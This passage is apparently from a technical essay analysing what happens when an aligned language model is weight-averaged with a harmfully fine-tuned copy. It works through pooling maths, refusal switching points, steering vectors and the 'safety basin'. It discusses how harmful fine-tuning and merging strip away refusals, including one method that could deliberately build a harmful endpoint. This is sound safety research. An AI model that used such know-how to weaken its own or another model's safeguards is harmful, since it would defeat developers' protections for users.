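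The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance in harmful-or-safe labels that lies between prompts. For these three prompts, it is about 0.19 under the logarithmic pool and 0.003 under the linear one. Logarithmic pooling therefore moves the midpoint model towards switching by prompt, but each prompt would still get both refusals and compliance on repeated draws. How far a real model moves this way depends on how widely its parents' log-odds vary from prompt to prompt. That variation also determines the mixing weight at which each prompt switches from mostly refusing to mostly complying.

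### When a compromise is available

With only two outcomes, refusing and complying, neither pool can produce a graded response. Suppose instead that the first token can lead to a refusal, full compliance, or a hedge that gives some general information and withholds the rest. The two parents have opposite preferences between refusing and complying, but each hedges about a tenth of the time.

| Response | Aligned model | Harmful model | Logarithmic pool at α = 0.5 | Linear pool at α = 0.5 |
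|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Comply | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Hedge | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean for refusing is √(0.900 × 0.001) = 0.03, and it is the same for complying. For hedging it is 0.099. These add up to 0.159, so the hedge gets 0.099/0.159, or about 62%. The midpoint model therefore usually hedges, even though both parents seldom do. In general, the most likely response at α = 0.5 is the one with the largest product of the parents' probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* has a similar example about a monster hiding under one of several beds, in which the logarithmic pool settles on a bed that both forecasters consider possible.

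*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* gives a result that helps explain this. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q, and it is very large if p often produces something that q almost never would. The logarithmic pool is the distribution p that minimises

(1 − α)KL(p‖p₀) + αKL(p‖p₁)

It therefore avoids responses that are very unlikely under either parent. The linear pool minimises the same sum with the divergences reversed, KL(p₀‖p) and KL(p₁‖p). These are large if the pool almost never produces a response that a parent often produces, so the linear pool has to keep the most common responses of both parents.

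The hedge gains this advantage only if both parents give it enough probability. Suppose the harmful model complies with probability 0.9989, refuses with 0.001 and hedges with 0.0001, while the aligned model stays the same. The logarithmic midpoint then gives the hedge a probability of about 5%, almost the same as the linear pool.

For the midpoint to amplify hedging, the parents must also hedge with the same tokens, because the logarithmic pool works on individual tokens. Suppose each parent still hedges 9.9% of the time, but the aligned model nearly always starts its hedges with one word and the harmful model with another. If each gives the other's word a probability of only 0.0001, hedges make up about 9% of the midpoint's responses instead of 62%.

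This suggests that the graded pattern depends on the aligned parent's training. A model that always refuses flatly gives partial answers almost no probability. A model trained like GPT-5 to help as far as is safe often gives partial answers, and a light harmful fine-tune might leave some of that tendency in place. If so, merging the second model with its harmful fine-tune should produce true blends more often than doing the same with the first. This prediction follows from the formula and assumes that averaging the weights also averages the logits.

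### Where the approximation fails

The linear approximation becomes less reliable as the distance between the endpoints grows. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) prove that averaging weights gives the same outputs as averaging predictions, up to an error that grows with the square of the distance between the models and their average. The proof doesn't give the size of the error for any particular pair of models.

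Much of the error comes from parts of the network that interact. In the toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then another, the output depends on the product of the two weights. If fine-tuning changes the first weight by a and the second by b, the average of the parents' outputs exceeds the output of the averaged network by

α(1 − α) × a × b

times the input. If fine-tuning changes only one of the weights, the error is zero. If it raises both from 1 to 1.1, the midpoint error is 0.0025, which is tiny next to the total change in output of 0.21. But if it changes both from 1 to 0, the parents' outputs average 0.5 and the averaged network gives 0.25.

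Something similar could happen with refusals if one component detects a harmful request, a second turns that signal into a refusal, and harmful fine-tuning disables both. At the midpoint, each would work at half strength, so together they would produce only a quarter of the original effect. The chance of refusing the first prompt above would then be 0.19 instead of 0.64. If either component could produce a refusal alone, the midpoint would keep three quarters of the effect, and the chance would be 0.93. Interactions between components can therefore raise or lower the chance of refusal, and different prompts may rely on different components.

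Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, estimate how much such nonlinearity matters for the loss. They compare a "soup", which averages the weights of fine-tuned models, with an ensemble that averages their logits. For two models, their approximation is

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) × (−d²L_soup/dα² + β²E[Var(Δf)])

Here L is the loss, and Δf is the difference between the two parents' logits for each possible output. The variance is over outputs drawn from the soup's probabilities, and E averages it over inputs. β rescales the logits so that the soup is neither overconfident nor underconfident, and β = 1 leaves them unchanged.

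The second-derivative term is the curvature of the loss along the line. Even if the logits are linear, softmax makes the loss curve by exactly the amount in the variance term, so the two terms cancel and the soup matches the ensemble. Any difference between the soup and the ensemble therefore comes from curvature in the network itself. The factor α(1 − α)/2 is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 1/8, and falls to 0.045 at α = 0.1.

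*Model soups* notes that the variance term is small if the parents have similar logits or if the soup is confident. Neither is true of an aligned and a harmful model at the token that determines whether the response refuses or complies. On the first prompt above, the parents' refusal log-odds differ by 8.07, so with β = 1 the variance is 8.07² × 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ 15. An eighth of that is 1.9, a large difference in loss for a single token. The curvature term may well cancel it, but since the variance term isn't small, the cancellation would have to come from the network being close to linear.

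The formula also assumes that the logits are roughly linear. *Model soups* tested it on image classifiers and found that its predictions correlated strongly with the true differences once the test excluded models trained with the highest learning rate, whose weights had moved a long way. A harmful fine-tune could be similarly hard to predict even if its weights have moved less, because Chen and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning moves weights in nearly the worst possible directions.

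### Tests on image classifiers

Most direct comparisons between averaged weights and averaged outputs come from image classifiers. In 2021, Wortsman and colleagues interpolated between the weights of CLIP, a model that can classify images without task-specific training, and those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. CLIP scored 76.6% on ImageNet, the fine-tuned copy 86.2% and the midpoint model 86.8%. On ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that an older classifier got wrong, the same three models scored 77.6%, 65.4% and 79.9%. Choosing between CLIP and the fine-tuned copy at random for each image would have averaged 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.5% on ImageNet-A.

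The midpoint model clearly did not choose a parent at random. But these results can't show whether it pooled probabilities linearly or logarithmically, because a classifier reports only its most probable answer, much like a language model under greedy decoding. Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned only the last layer, which makes averaging weights exactly the same as averaging logits. When they averaged the probabilities instead, accuracy was about the same.

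These last-layer experiments illustrate the influence of the more confident parent. When the parents disagreed and the midpoint model's prediction matched one of them, it matched the fine-tuned model more often on ImageNet and CLIP more often on most of the test sets with unusual images. In each case, the parent it matched more often also had the larger gap between its top two logits on that data. A logarithmic pool of an aligned and a harmful model might likewise resemble different parents on different kinds of prompt.

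When fine-tuning changes all the layers, averaged weights and averaged outputs still tend to give similar accuracy if the models are close. In *Model soups*, the two methods scored about the same for pairs of classifiers trained with small learning rates, but averaging the logits worked better for pairs trained with high learning rates. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging weights was slightly but consistently more accurate than averaging predictions on pictures of household and office objects. But averaging weights could fail if the training settings were extreme or the classifiers' last layers started from different random values.

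Accuracy is a weak test of whether the two methods give the same probabilities. Two models can agree on the most likely answer while one gives it a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95, and this difference matters a great deal to the question of blending or switching. *Model soups* found a sign of such a discrepancy in calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match the frequency of correct answers. Averaging the outputs of several models usually improves calibration, but averaging the weights of 20 classifiers that differed only in their random seed did not bring the same improvement.

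Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, compared the probabilities and logits themselves. They trained pairs of image classifiers from separate random starts, reordered the hidden units of one to match the other, and mixed either the weights or the logits. For fully trained networks, they report the following averages, with each method using the mixing weight that worked best on a separate set of images.

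| Method | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 94.95% | 0.235 |
| Mixed weights | 95.16% | 0.222 |
| Mixed logits | 95.79% | 0.185 |
| Mixed probabilities | 95.74% | 0.167 |

Mixing logits and mixing probabilities gave almost the same accuracy but noticeably different losses, so accuracy is again a poor guide to the pooling rule. The results of mixing weights did not match those of either method.

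Mixing two models' logits moves the logits for an image in a straight line from one parent's values to the other's. Kiss and colleagues measured the angle between this line and the direction in which mixing the weights moved the logits. The angle was large near the first parent, so even a small step in the weights moved the logits in a substantially different direction from the line. They also measured the KL divergence between the even mixture of logits and the other mixtures. Mixing the weights brought the probabilities only modestly closer to those of the even logit mixture.

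A weight-mixed model close to one parent mostly kept that parent's answers. For the widest networks, at a mixing weight of 0.1, it gave the nearer parent's first choice on about 9,880 of 10,000 test images and that parent's second choice on 111. When mixing changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the new answer matched the further parent's only about as often as it matched an unrelated third model's. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the further parent sharpens the nearer one's decisions without passing on its own specific answers. If so, a logarithmic pool would be a poor model of how the parents combine.

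These are strong reasons to doubt that mixing weights always amounts to mixing logits, but the experiment differs from the present case in two ways. An aligned model and its harmful fine-tune share nearly all their training, whereas these classifiers shared none, and matching their hidden units can only partly make up for that. The two classifiers had also learned the same task, so they disagreed on few images, while an aligned model and a harmful one are built to disagree.

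### Evidence from models with a shared ancestor

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, studied models that are closer to this case: copies of one pre-trained network that they or others had fine-tuned on different tasks. They looked inside the networks, at the features (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next). At each layer, the features of the weight-averaged model were approximately the average of its parents' features, a property they call cross-task linearity:

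features of averaged weights ≈ average of the parents' features

The cosine similarity between the merged model's features and the weighted average of its parents' features was close to 1, even where the parents' features differed clearly. The ratio of the two lengths was also close to 1. Both results held at mixing weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, in networks ranging from small digit classifiers to T5, an older language model, and for models with no low-loss line between their weights. If the property extends to the last layer, averaging the weights approximately averages the logits.

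The length of the averaged features matters too. If they pointed in the right direction but were 20% too short, all differences between logits would shrink by 20%, which has the same effect as sampling at a higher temperature. The refusal probabilities for the three example prompts would then be 0.61, 0.80 and 0.36 instead of 0.64, 0.85 and 0.32. They would be a little closer together but in the same order, and each would stay on the same side of one half.

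A small error in direction could do more damage. When two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is still 14% of its length. Features have thousands of dimensions, and a model may rely on only one or a few directions to decide whether to refuse. If the error fell along those directions, the chance of a refusal could be far from the prediction even though the features as a whole looked almost perfectly averaged. Zhou and colleagues' results make approximate logit averaging plausible, but their experiments did not test refusals.

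Larger language models also seem to be close to linear after some kinds of fine-tuning. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measures the error of the same kind of linear approximation, starting from the pre-trained weights, in four models with 7 to 34 billion weights. The errors ranged from 0.0007 to 0.018 on a coin-flip task and on labelling the sentiment of film reviews, and they were several times smaller in the two largest models than in the two smallest. These tasks are narrow and harmless, and the weights may not need to change much to learn them. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to keep a model in the linear regime by regularising its fine-tuning. A developer could use this method to deliberately train a harmful endpoint that pools logarithmically with the aligned one.

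In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of texts while language models underwent reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Straight lines fitted most tokens' log-probabilities well over the course of training, with R², the share of the variation that the line explains, typically near 0.8. They fitted most individual weights about as well. Tokens whose log-probability changed more also tended to follow a straighter line, which is encouraging because the log-probabilities of refusal tokens would change a lot between an aligned and a harmful model.

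If the weights and the log-probabilities both change steadily over training, the log-probabilities must change fairly steadily with the weights. But Wang and colleagues measured along the path that training took, not along the straight line between two models, and an R² of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, is a common way to make harmful models, and there the weights followed a much less direct path, with R² values around 0.4. The approximation could still hold, because the weights can take a winding path to an endpoint while the logits are nearly linear along the straight line back. However, the results for reinforcement learning may not carry over to models trained this way.

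A direct test would take little compute. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a way to sample from an actual mixture of logits. The method runs a reference model and an aligned version of it side by side, combines their logits and draws each token from the result. This takes twice the time and memory of running one model. An experimenter could do the same with an aligned model and its harmful fine-tune, then compare the resulting probabilities with those of the weight-averaged model.

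The experimenter could read the first token's probabilities directly from the model, without sampling. Under logarithmic pooling, the log-odds between any two tokens should change linearly with α. Near the aligned end, at α = 0.1, linear pooling would give compliance rates of 10.6% and 9.8% on the first two example prompts, while logarithmic pooling would give only 2.2% and 0.3%.

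## From token probabilities to a whole response on each prompt

A midpoint model might be equally likely to start a refusal or an offer of help at the first token, but this alone would not show which pattern its responses follow. The pattern also depends on what its parent models would write after each opening.

### How the opening settles the rest

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the midpoint model answers the request for a fake bank message with a response that begins "I can't". Responses that begin this way are usually refusals, so both parents are likely to give a high probability to continuing the refusal.

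If both parents give the next token the same probability p, pooling leaves it unchanged, because p^(1 − α) × p^α = p and (1 − α)p + αp = p. Blending therefore happens only at tokens where the parents' probabilities differ. If they differ only at the opening, the midpoint model has an intermediate chance of refusing, but each response is either a complete refusal or full compliance.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that the aligned models of the time came close to this. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests. The pre-trained model behind it gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the shorter opening "I cannot", the share was 16.4%, so the first word or two did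 not fully determine the response. Supplying the beginning of a harmful answer raised the aligned models' rate of harmful responses from near zero to over 50%. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the aligned and pre-trained models' next-token probabilities was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

Harmful fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of the first few response tokens the most, although a harmfully fine-tuned model is not the same as a pre-trained one. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps.

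In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned five aligned models on 300 harmful examples each. Before and after fine-tuning, they added up the probabilities of 22 common refusal openings in response to harmful requests. Across the models, the total ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it fell from 0.86 to 0.05. An aligned model and its harmful fine-tune can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to begin with a refusal.

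### Responses that change course

A response can also begin with a refusal and then give harmful content. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a different set of 300 examples, all about cyberattacks, and sent it 110 harmful requests. The fine-tuned model still gave refusal openings a probability of at least 0.3 on every request, but 83 of the 110 responses followed this pattern. This happened even on 22 of the 32 requests where the refusal probability was above 0.9.

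These two fine-tunes of the same model appear to have removed its safety behavior at different points in the response. The first changed the opening, while the second left much of the opening intact but changed what followed. Tian and colleagues tested them on different requests, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Still, a merged model could behave differently depending on which of the two is its harmful endpoint. With the first, it would tend to produce whole refusals and whole harmful answers, while with the second, it could mix refusal and harmful content in one response.

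How often a merged model produces such mixtures depends on the pooling rule. Suppose that after each sentence of a refusal, the harmful model has a 30% chance of turning to harmful content and the aligned model has a one in 10,000 chance. Over ten sentences, the harmful model would turn 97% of the time. Pooling the two chances linearly gives 15% per sentence and 80% over ten sentences. Pooling them logarithmically gives 0.65% per sentence and 6% over ten, because logarithmic pooling keeps a turn rare if either model almost never makes it. If averaging weights does average logits, the midpoint model should mostly finish the refusals it starts.

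The reverse change, from compliance back to refusal, requires an aligned parent that can still refuse in the middle of a response, and ordinary aligned models seldom can. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), models that had refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests refused fewer than 10% of them when supplied with the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained to recover from harmful openings refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time.

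Zhang and colleagues also found that the ordinary models still carried information about harm at this stage. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and read the model's internal state at that point. Using that state, a linear classifier could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. When well-aligned models continued from the inserted marker, they usually refused. Without the marker, this information had little effect on the next token. An ordinary aligned parent would therefore do little to stop a harmful answer that the midpoint model had already begun, but a parent trained to recover might often stop one.

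### Pooling tokens and pooling responses

Because the parents can disagree after the opening, pooling their token probabilities is not the same as pooling the probabilities of their whole responses. Write P₀(y) and P₁(y) for the probabilities that the aligned and harmful models give to a whole response y. A logarithmic pool of whole responses gives y the probability

P₀(y)^(1 − α) × P₁(y)^α / Z

with one constant Z for all responses. Pooling logarithmically at every token instead gives

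P₀(y)^(1 − α) × P₁(y)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)

where each Zₜ makes the probabilities at token t add up to one and depends on the text so far. Zₜ equals 1 if the parents agree about that token and is smaller if they disagree. Dividing by small numbers raises the result, so pooling token by token favours responses along which the parents keep disagreeing. Pooling whole responses has no such bias, because it takes all later disagreements into account when weighting each opening.

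For the first of the three example prompts, the aligned model begins with a refusal 99% of the time and the harmful model 3% of the time. Suppose both always finish a refusal once they have begun one. After a compliant opening, however, the aligned model turns back 90% of the time and the harmful model 2% of the time. At α = 0.5, the four possible pools then give these probabilities:

| Response | Logarithmic, by token | Logarithmic, by response | Linear, by token | Linear, by response |
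|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses from the start | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Complies throughout | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Begins to comply, then turns back | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Only the last column is a switch by sample in the strict sense, in which one parent writes the whole response. To produce it one token at a time, a model would have to keep changing the harmful parent's share to

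αP₁(text so far) / ((1 − α)P₀(text so far) + αP₁(text so far))

After a compliant opening, this share would rise from 0.5 to 0.99. A weight-averaged network has a fixed mixing weight and no explicit step for updating it. If averaging weights averages logits, the network's responses would follow the first column, and about one in nine would turn back midway.

If the parents agree on everything after the opening, pooling by token gives the same result as pooling by response. A weight-averaged model could then appear to follow one parent in each response, because the opening would determine the rest.

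### The switching point

For a prompt on which the opening does settle the response, one number describes when the merged model changes sides. Let s₀ be the aligned model's refusal log-odds and s₁ the harmful model's. If the logits change linearly with the weights, the refusal log-odds at mixing weight α are

s(α) = (1 − α)s₀ + αs₁

Refusing and complying are equally likely when s(α) = 0, and solving for α gives the switching point:

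α* = s₀/(s₀ − s₁)

For the first prompt, s₀ = ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 and s₁ = ln(0.03/0.97) = −3.48, so α* = 4.60/8.07 = 0.57. For each of the three prompts, the table gives the switching point and the range of mixing weights over which refusing and complying both have at least a 10% chance.

| Prompt | s₀ | s₁ | Switching point α* | Both outcomes at least 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.60 | −3.48 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 |
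| Second | 6.91 | −3.48 | 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.88 |
| Third | 1.99 | −3.48 | 0.36 | 0 to 0.77 |

With greedy decoding, each prompt switches from refusal to compliance at its own α*. At α = 0.5, the model refuses the first two prompts and complies with the third, so the prompt alone determines which it does. With random sampling, the model may either refuse or comply with the same prompt over much of the interpolation path.

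The range of α over which the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies narrows as the gap between the parents' log-odds, s₀ − s₁, grows. The chance of refusing falls from 90% to 10% over an α interval of 4.39/(s₀ − s₁), which is 0.54 for the first prompt. For the chance of compliance to rise from 5% to 95% between α = 0.48 and α = 0.52, the gap would have to be about 147, and each parent would then give the other's choice a probability of around one in 10³². If a tester sampled a single prompt repeatedly and found such a sudden change, the logits were almost certainly not changing linearly with α.

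Sampling temperature changes the width of the range but not the switching point. If one token begins every refusal and another begins every compliant response, a temperature T divides the log-odds between them by T. At T = 0.1, the first prompt's range narrows from 0.54 to about 0.05, and it shrinks to zero under greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches zero.

A switching point falls below 0.5 when the harmful model's preference for complying is stronger than the aligned model's preference for refusing. Tian and colleagues' measurements suggest that this could be common. For a prompt whose refusal probability fell from 0.86 to 0.05, as the total for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did, α* would be 0.38. Even the combination of their figures that gives the highest α*, a fall from 0.92 to 0.07, puts it at 0.49. These totals cover many requests, so individual prompts could have switching points well above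 or below these values. The 22 openings also may not cover every refusal.

Some prompts have no switching point, because the same response is more likely under both parent models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 73.0% of one set of malicious coding requests before harmful fine-tuning and 97.8% afterwards. On a second set, the figures were 25.3% and 97.0%. Merging the two models could therefore produce a much larger change on the second set, even if the switching points in both sets had the same distribution.

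### From switching points to the average curve

With greedy decoding, the harm rate at a mixing weight α is the share of prompts that have a switching point below α or that the aligned model already complied with. The harm rate rises sharply over a short range of α if most switching points are close together, and gradually if they are spread out, even though each prompt still flips abruptly.

With sampling, each prompt contributes its own S-shaped curve,

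chance of complying = 1/(1 + e^s(α))

and the harm rate is the average of these curves. Suppose the switching points follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 and every prompt has a log-odds gap of 8. The table shows how much of the path the harm rate then needs to climb from 10% to 90%.

| Standard deviation of the switching points | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
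| 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Greedy decoding produces an abrupt change in the first row and a gradual one in the second, but random sampling produces a gradual change in both. A gradual average curve is therefore weak evidence about individual prompts. A rise that takes 0.56 of the path could come equally from random sampling when nearly all prompts switch at the same point or from greedy decoding when their switching points have a standard deviation of 0.22.

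Running the same test with both sampling and greedy decoding would help separate these cases, and each run needs only one response per prompt. If the curve becomes much steeper with greedy decoding, the switching points lie close together and most of the gradual change came from random sampling on each prompt. If the curve hardly changes, most of the variation is between prompts. For the same reason, a step-like drop in safety along a path is easier to explain if the testers used greedy decoding.

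### Refusal as a function of steering strength

Researchers have made more detailed measurements of a different intervention, activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activations while it runs. The vector is usually the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Adding it makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Steering doesn't change the weights or involve a second model, but the experimenter can vary its strength much like a mixing weight.

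Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, made steering vectors from eleven kinds of refusal and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 44% of the harmful prompts without steering. With a vector made from safety refusals, the rate rose to 49% at strength 0.5, 58% at strength 1 and 99% at strength 2.5. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 26% to 31% at strength 1 and to 100% at strength 2.5.

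The steepness of the rise depended on the vector. With a vector from refusals to help with crimes, Gemma-2-9B refused 22%, 66% and 100% of the harmless prompts at strengths 10, 30 and 60. With a vector from refusals of incomplete requests, the rates were 20%, 38% and 47%. Prompts that flip at different strengths would produce gradual curves like these, but the rates alone can't rule out that the response to a given prompt varies by chance. The curves also depend on the mixture of prompts, and Joad and colleagues deliberately included many that the models had handled wrongly.

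*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a switching point. The researchers steered the model at every whole-number strength on each prompt and recorded the lowest strength that flipped its response. For Tülu-3-8B, an openly documented chat model, the median was 5 on two sets of harmful prompts. They steered the model towards refusing on harmless prompts, where the median was 5 for ordinary instructions but only 3 and 1 for two sets designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

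This agrees with the formula for α*, which implies that a prompt flips early if the model only slightly prefers its original response. If steering lowers the refusal log-odds by a constant amount g per unit of strength, a harmful prompt flips at strength s₀/g. The switching point s₀/(s₀ − s₁) also rises with s₀, though it depends on the harmful model as well. If g and s₁ vary little between prompts, both methods should flip the prompts in roughly the same order. The medians don't show how widely prompts vary within each set, which determines the shape of the average curve.

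### The best mixing weight for each image

Image classifiers provide a looser comparison, because researchers have chosen mixing weights for individual inputs. Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, interpolated between CLIP and a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, but gave each test image its own mixing weight. To estimate how much this could help, they used the image's correct label y to set the fine-tuned model's share to

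p₁(y) / (p₀(y) + p₁(y))

which has the same form as the adjustable share above, at α = 0.5. The shares ranged from 0 to 1 within every test set. Accuracy on five sets of unusual images averaged 60.6%, compared with 51.0% for a single mixing weight chosen on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 48.5% for CLIP alone.

Oh and colleagues calculated these shares from the two endpoint models and did not look for the weight at which each answer changed, so the shares are not switching points. The formula also moves the mixture towards whichever parent was right, so some of the gain comes from knowing the correct label. When they replaced the label with each parent's confidence, the average fell to 54.4%. That is still better than a single mixing weight, so different points on the path work best for different images. But this result does not show how widely the switching points of harmful prompts would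 vary.

### When more aligned weights mean fewer refusals

The formula for α* assumes that moving the weights towards the aligned model raises the refusal log-odds at a constant rate. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) report results in *Localizing Safety Alignment* that seem to conflict with this assumption. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which often complies with harmful requests, and replaced parts of it with the corresponding parts of RealSafe-R1-7B, a version with safety training. They tested the hybrids on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered.

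They focused on the feed-forward layers, which process each token's features separately, and divided them into seven blocks. At each step they transplanted whichever remaining block added the most refusals. On one set of 30 prompts, refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 when they added the seventh. They ran six such sequences, across two pairs of models and three sets of 30 prompts, and in five of them adding an aligned block reduced refusals at some point. In another sequence, on 100 prompts, refusals rose from 13 to 64 and then fell to 61.

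Some of this could be chance. A net loss of three refusals in 100 is small, and the method makes a late drop more likely. At each step, Zong and colleagues kept the block that scored best on the same prompts they used to report the result, which tends to inflate the count. At the last step only one block was left, so selection could not inflate the count.

Refusal counts can also be misleading about log-odds. On the 100 prompts, transplanting all the feed-forward layers produced 61 refusals, and transplanting all the attention layers, which move information between tokens, produced 8. The full safety-trained model refused all 100. The first two counts needn't add up to 100 even if the log-odds add up perfectly. If refusing a prompt requires the log-odds to rise by 6, and one set of layers raises them by 5 and the other by 3, the model will refuse only when both sets are transplanted.

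A fall is harder to explain this way, because it requires an aligned block that lowers the refusal log-odds on some prompts. Tests of single layers are more direct evidence of interactions. On one set of 30 prompts, transplanting layer 8 produced 5 refusals and transplanting layer 10 produced 1, but transplanting both produced none. If the two effects added up, layer 10 would have to make refusal less likely on all five prompts refused with layer 8, and layer 8 would have to make it less likely on the one refused with layer 10. An interaction seems more likely, though with so few refusals the result could also be chance.

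Interactions between transplanted blocks need not be as strong when one interpolates. A transplanted block receives its input from layers with which it was never trained, whereas interpolation moves every layer by the same fraction at once. The effect of interactions between pairs of components on the path can be written as an extra term:

s(α) = (1 − α)s₀ + αs₁ + cα(1 − α)

The constant c measures the strength of the interaction for that prompt. If c lies between −(s₀ − s₁) and s₀ − s₁, the log-odds fall as α rises, and the prompt still has exactly one switching point. Only a stronger interaction could make refusals more likely as the harmful model's share grows.

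Even a weaker interaction could move the switching point far. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning disables a harm detector and a refusal component together, c = −(s₀ − s₁), and the first prompt's switching point falls from 0.57 to 0.34. If either component alone is enough to produce a refusal, c has the opposite sign and the switching point rises to 0.75.

Tian and colleagues provide some evidence about which components change. After harmful fine-tuning, three models gave harmful responses to between 97% and 98.5% of the harmful requests tested, yet linear classifiers could still use the models' internal activations to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly broke the link between detecting harm and refusing. If so, the interaction would be weak and the formula for α* more accurate. However, Tian and colleagues trained new classifiers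 for the fine-tuned models, and in a separate test of five models, the direction that distinguished harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 54° on average. Because the models had come to represent this distinction differently, averaging the weights could still weaken both the detection of harm and the refusal that depends on it.

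## Harm measured along paths between safer and less safe models

Several groups have measured harmful behaviour at many points between two models, and their curves are quite different. On one path harmful behaviour doesn't change at first, on another most of the change comes in the first tenth, and one merged model was safer than both its parents. In most cases the less safe model was a pre-trained model or one fine-tuned on harmless data, and only two experiments used one trained on harmful examples. For each path, α is the share of the less safe model.

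### From a chat model back to its pre-trained base

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, interpolated between Llama-2-7B-Chat and the pre-trained Llama-2-7B in 20 steps. At each step they sent the model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They used deterministic decoding, so each request got one fixed response. They counted a response as harmful unless it contained a stock refusal phrase, and they call the resulting harm rate the attack success rate.

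The two models expect differently formatted input, so Peng and colleagues measured harm along the path twice, once with plain text and once with the chat model's format. The chat format includes a system prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and safe. The chat model was far safer than the base model in both formats. With the chat format, the harm rate also stayed level for some distance from the chat model towards the base. This surprised them, because fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo the chat model's safety, which might suggest that a small change to its weights in any direction would make it unsafe.

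The curve is less reliable at the base model's end. With the chat format, the base model's measured harm rate was below 100% only because it repeated the system prompt and the judge misclassified that text as a refusal.

The test used one deterministic response per prompt and a yes-or-no harm label, so every intermediate harm rate on this path is a split between prompts. A rate of 30%, for example, would mean that 24 of the 80 requests got a harmful label, and a second run would give the same 24. Such a test can't detect a switch by sample, the graded pattern or a mixture inside one response. It could have shown where each prompt switches, but the published curve gives only the overall rate.

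### The safety basin and its step-like edge

Peng and colleagues then tested whether a similar flat region surrounds the chat model in other directions. They added random noise to the weights, without using a second model, and scaled it so that at a strength of 0.5 the noise in each layer was half as large as the layer's own weights. They tested four chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, with 7 or 8 billion weights each). In all four, safety held steady up to some strength and then collapsed almost like a step function. They named the safe region the safety basin. A second judge and a second set of prompts gave the same shape, and the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion one.

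It would be easy to take this step as a finding about merged models, but it comes from adding noise. There is no harmful parent at the far end, only an increasingly damaged copy of the safe model. Peng and colleagues print responses from one random direction to a request for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses:

| Noise strength | Response to the virus request | Response to a simple sum about spending |
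|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Broken text | Broken text |
| −0.25 | Fluent "guidelines" with no refusal | Correct |
| 0 | Refusal | Correct |
| 0.25 | Refusal | Fluent, but fails to find the answer |
| 0.5 | Broken text | Broken text |

A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count both the broken text and the fluent response at −0.25 as harmful. The fluent response begins by advising the user to identify the needs of the person or organisation they want to help, which is of little use to someone writing malware. In this example at least, the edge of the basin marks where refusals stop, which may not be where dangerous help begins. The model does stay fluent for a while beyond the edge, and its perplexity on ordinary prompts remained low until the noise strength passed about 0.4.

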